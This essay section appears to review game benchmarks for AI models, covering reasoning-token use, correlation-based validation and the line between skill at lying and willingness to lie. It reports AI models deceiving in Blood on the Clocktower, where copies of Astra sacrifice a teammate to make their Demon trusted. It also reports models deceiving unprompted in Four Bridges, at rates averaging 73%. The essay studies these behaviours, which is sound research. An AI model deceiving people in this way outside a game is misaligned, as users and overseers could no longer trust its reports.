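A model's results in a game may also depend on how much it thinks about that game. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, were close overall but had opposite strengths. Opus 5 beat Sol in four board games, where it used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces while thinking) per turn. Sol won at poker (118 matches to 82) and Bargaining (eight to two, with 12 draws), and used about twice as many tokens as Opus 5 in both.

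Token use doesn't fully explain the results. Sol and Opus 5 used nearly the same number of tokens at chess, yet Sol won every game. In the Coin Game, a team game of collecting coins, Opus 5 used three times as many tokens as Sol, but each model won seven matches and the other 26 were draws.

### Lying as a team

The ten-game suite doesn't include Werewolf or any other game built around lying in conversation. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) tested models on Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. The evil players know each other, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players don't know who is on which side, and they win if the group votes to execute the Demon. Every player has a special power, and some of the information good players receive may be false.

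Patel spent about $20,000 building the software and running 386 games. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the highest rating, about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that February. That gap implies that GPT-6 Astra would win about 92% of games between the two.

In one game, copies of Astra were evil and copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were good. Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil. An evil teammate whose power didn't require staying alive suggested that the Demon accuse him. The group executed the teammate, and a good player whose power reveals the roles of executed players confirmed that he was evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player in the game, and evil won. The trick worked because the evil players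 predicted that true information would support their lie.

Several copies of a model have to keep a shared story consistent under questioning to win as evil, and they have to combine evidence that may be false and decide whom to trust to win as good. Astra's lead means it is much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at some mixture of these skills, but a single rating doesn't separate skill at lying from skill at detecting lies.

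Clocktower Radio, an independent benchmark of the same game, reports results for good and evil separately. Its top two models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, have almost identical ratings of 1,747 and 1,743. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% as good and 58% as evil. This suggests that Kimi is the better liar, but the evidence is weak. Kimi played 34 matches and MiMo played 26. If each match includes one game in each role, the 16-point gap in their win rates as evil has a margin of error of about 24 points.

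Testing a model in teams of its own copies also doesn't show how it would do in a team with other models or people. Copies may be unusually good at predicting what their teammates will say, which would help an evil team coordinate. They may also share blind spots, so a lie that fools one good player could fool all of them. A mixed team might be harder to organise and harder to deceive.

Patel's benchmark is good evidence that current models can carry out a joint deception, since the transcripts show them doing it. It can't show how often they come up with plans this clever, because Patel chose impressive examples. A gap of 430 points is convincing even after a modest number of games, but 386 games spread over many pairs of models are too few to rank models of similar strength. Beating another model also doesn't show how Astra would do against experienced human players.

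### What a correlation can prove

Designers often defend a new test by comparing its scores with those of older tests, but they draw opposite conclusions. SQUID GAME's correlation with Chatbot Arena was only about 0.37, and its designers suggested that it measures a separate ability. SepaRank, in which models earn points for questions that divide other models, had a correlation of 0.94 with an average of ordinary benchmarks. Han and colleagues, who designed it, take this as a sign that it measures general ability.

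Either conclusion could be right, but a correlation alone doesn't establish it. A low correlation may come from noise or a badly designed level, and a high one may mean that the new test repeats what the old ones already measured.

The 0.94 correlation also comes from only 11 models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.78 to 0.98. Those models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, which makes a high correlation more likely. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on two tests can correlate across a mix of old and new models even if the tests measure different skills.

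Suppose the benchmark average measures ability perfectly, and SepaRank's scores are ability plus random noise. The correlation is then

r = √(V / (V + N))

where V is the variance in ability among the models and N is the variance of the noise. A correlation of 0.94 means that V is about 7.6 times N. If the models had half the spread in ability, V would fall to a quarter of its value and the correlation to 0.81. With a quarter of the spread, it would be 0.57. A test can therefore agree closely with other benchmarks over a wide range of models and still be a poor guide to which of the leading models is best.

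Han and colleagues also compared individual tests with a general factor, a single number per model that best summarises its results across benchmarks. SepaRank and MMLU-Pro, a fixed multiple-choice exam, each had a correlation of 0.95 with that factor. On this evidence, a developer could get the same information from the exam, so SepaRank's advantage would have to be that it stays useful after models have mastered the exam.

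Better evidence that the results carry over would be test scores that predict performance outside the tests. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the abilities their games require are "directly applicable" to financial strategy, supply-chain planning and disaster response. However, their experiments cover only the games, and a model's rank at chess barely predicted its rank at poker. A useful study might check whether Bargaining ratings predict how well models negotiate real purchases. The ratings would need to predict this better than an average of ordinary benchmarks, since more capable models probably negotiate better anyway.

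### Unable or unwilling?

A model can also lose a game because it doesn't try to win or isn't willing to do what winning requires. It may decline to bluff, or write helpful questions when the game rewards hard ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did the latter in SepaRank by explaining its programs in comments. The score then reflects the model's inclinations as well as its ability.

Suppose one model lies in half of the games where a lie would help, and the other players believe it 80% of the time. A second model lies in all of those games, and the other players believe it 40% of the time. Both lie successfully in 40% of the games, so a test that counts successful lies would score them equally. But the second model lies twice as often without instructions, and if someone instructed both to lie whenever it helped, the first would succeed twice as often.

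Game Arena states the goal in its poker prompt, and in its Werewolf prompt it instructs models to put the team's victory ahead of their own survival, so that different aims don't distort the results. This helps only partly, because a model may not act on the stated goal. Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded far more often than the other models given the same poker prompt.

Designers can learn more by running the same game with and without the instruction to win at all costs. If a model bluffs well with the instruction but rarely bluffs without it, it can bluff but isn't inclined to. If it bluffs badly in both versions, it probably lacks the ability, though it could still be holding back.

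These tests can also record lies separately from wins. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on Werewolf, has both the speaker and the other players label each statement as deceptive or not. Researchers can therefore measure how often a model lies and how often the others notice, even when its team loses for another reason.

Ranking AI agents by wins would have been a poor measure of how much they deceived in Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games between AI agents. The impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers and seldom told outright lies. They became more evasive under pressure from other players, but this rarely improved their chances of winning.

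Another approach is to ask an outside observer to find the liars. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and Vats (2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, and asked it to identify the mafia. It did worse on 35 games played by GPT-4o than on 28 games played by people. Kao and Vats conclude that GPT-4o deceived better than people do. But the human games may have contained more clues for other reasons, such as better questions from the innocent players. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

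### Does lying in a game predict lying elsewhere?

There is a good argument that the ability to deceive carries over outside the game. A model that can keep a false story consistent for several game days, while predicting what others will find out, could probably use some of the same skills elsewhere. A poor result is weaker evidence that a model can't deceive, because it may have been unwilling to or may have misunderstood the rules.

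Willingness to lie is less likely than skill at lying to carry over from games like Werewolf and Clocktower, because the rules give some players a reason to lie and everyone knows it. WOLF cites a finding from MASK, an honesty benchmark, that larger models conceal lies more effectively but aren't necessarily more honest. Skill at lying and willingness to lie may therefore change separately as models improve.

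*Four Bridges* (2026) is better evidence of models' inclination to deceive because nobody told them to do it. In this game, some agents lack information that another agent has. All eight models deceived others, at rates from 6% to 100%, averaging 73%. Within the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families, more capable models were not less deceptive. However, the game was designed to bring out deception, so the 73% isn't an estimate of how often models deceive people in ordinary use.

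Four Bridges also provides some evidence that behaviour carries over. Two methods for making models more honest, developed and tested in other settings including Among Us, also worked in this game. This suggests that deception in the different settings has something in common. But the evidence is indirect, because a method could reduce lying in two games even if the models that lie most in one are not those that lie most in the other.

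Another result from the same study is evidence against a fixed tendency to deceive. Six of the eight models deceived less when the uninformed agents knew that one of the group had extra information, but not which one. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 continued to deceive at a high rate. If a small change in what the other agents know can alter most models' behaviour, a deception rate from one game may be a poor predictor of behaviour in a very different situation, such as reporting to a user on finished work.

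Researchers are still unsure how to measure deception. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf played in Chinese, drew its candidate measures from earlier research but notes that this research doesn't validate them as measures of deception by language models.

A direct test would measure the same models' lying in a game and their honesty in ordinary work, then check whether the two are correlated. No published study appears to have done this. With only eight models, even a fairly strong correlation could look like chance. Researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Ideally, the models would have similar overall ability, so that differences in ability don't produce the correlation by themselves.
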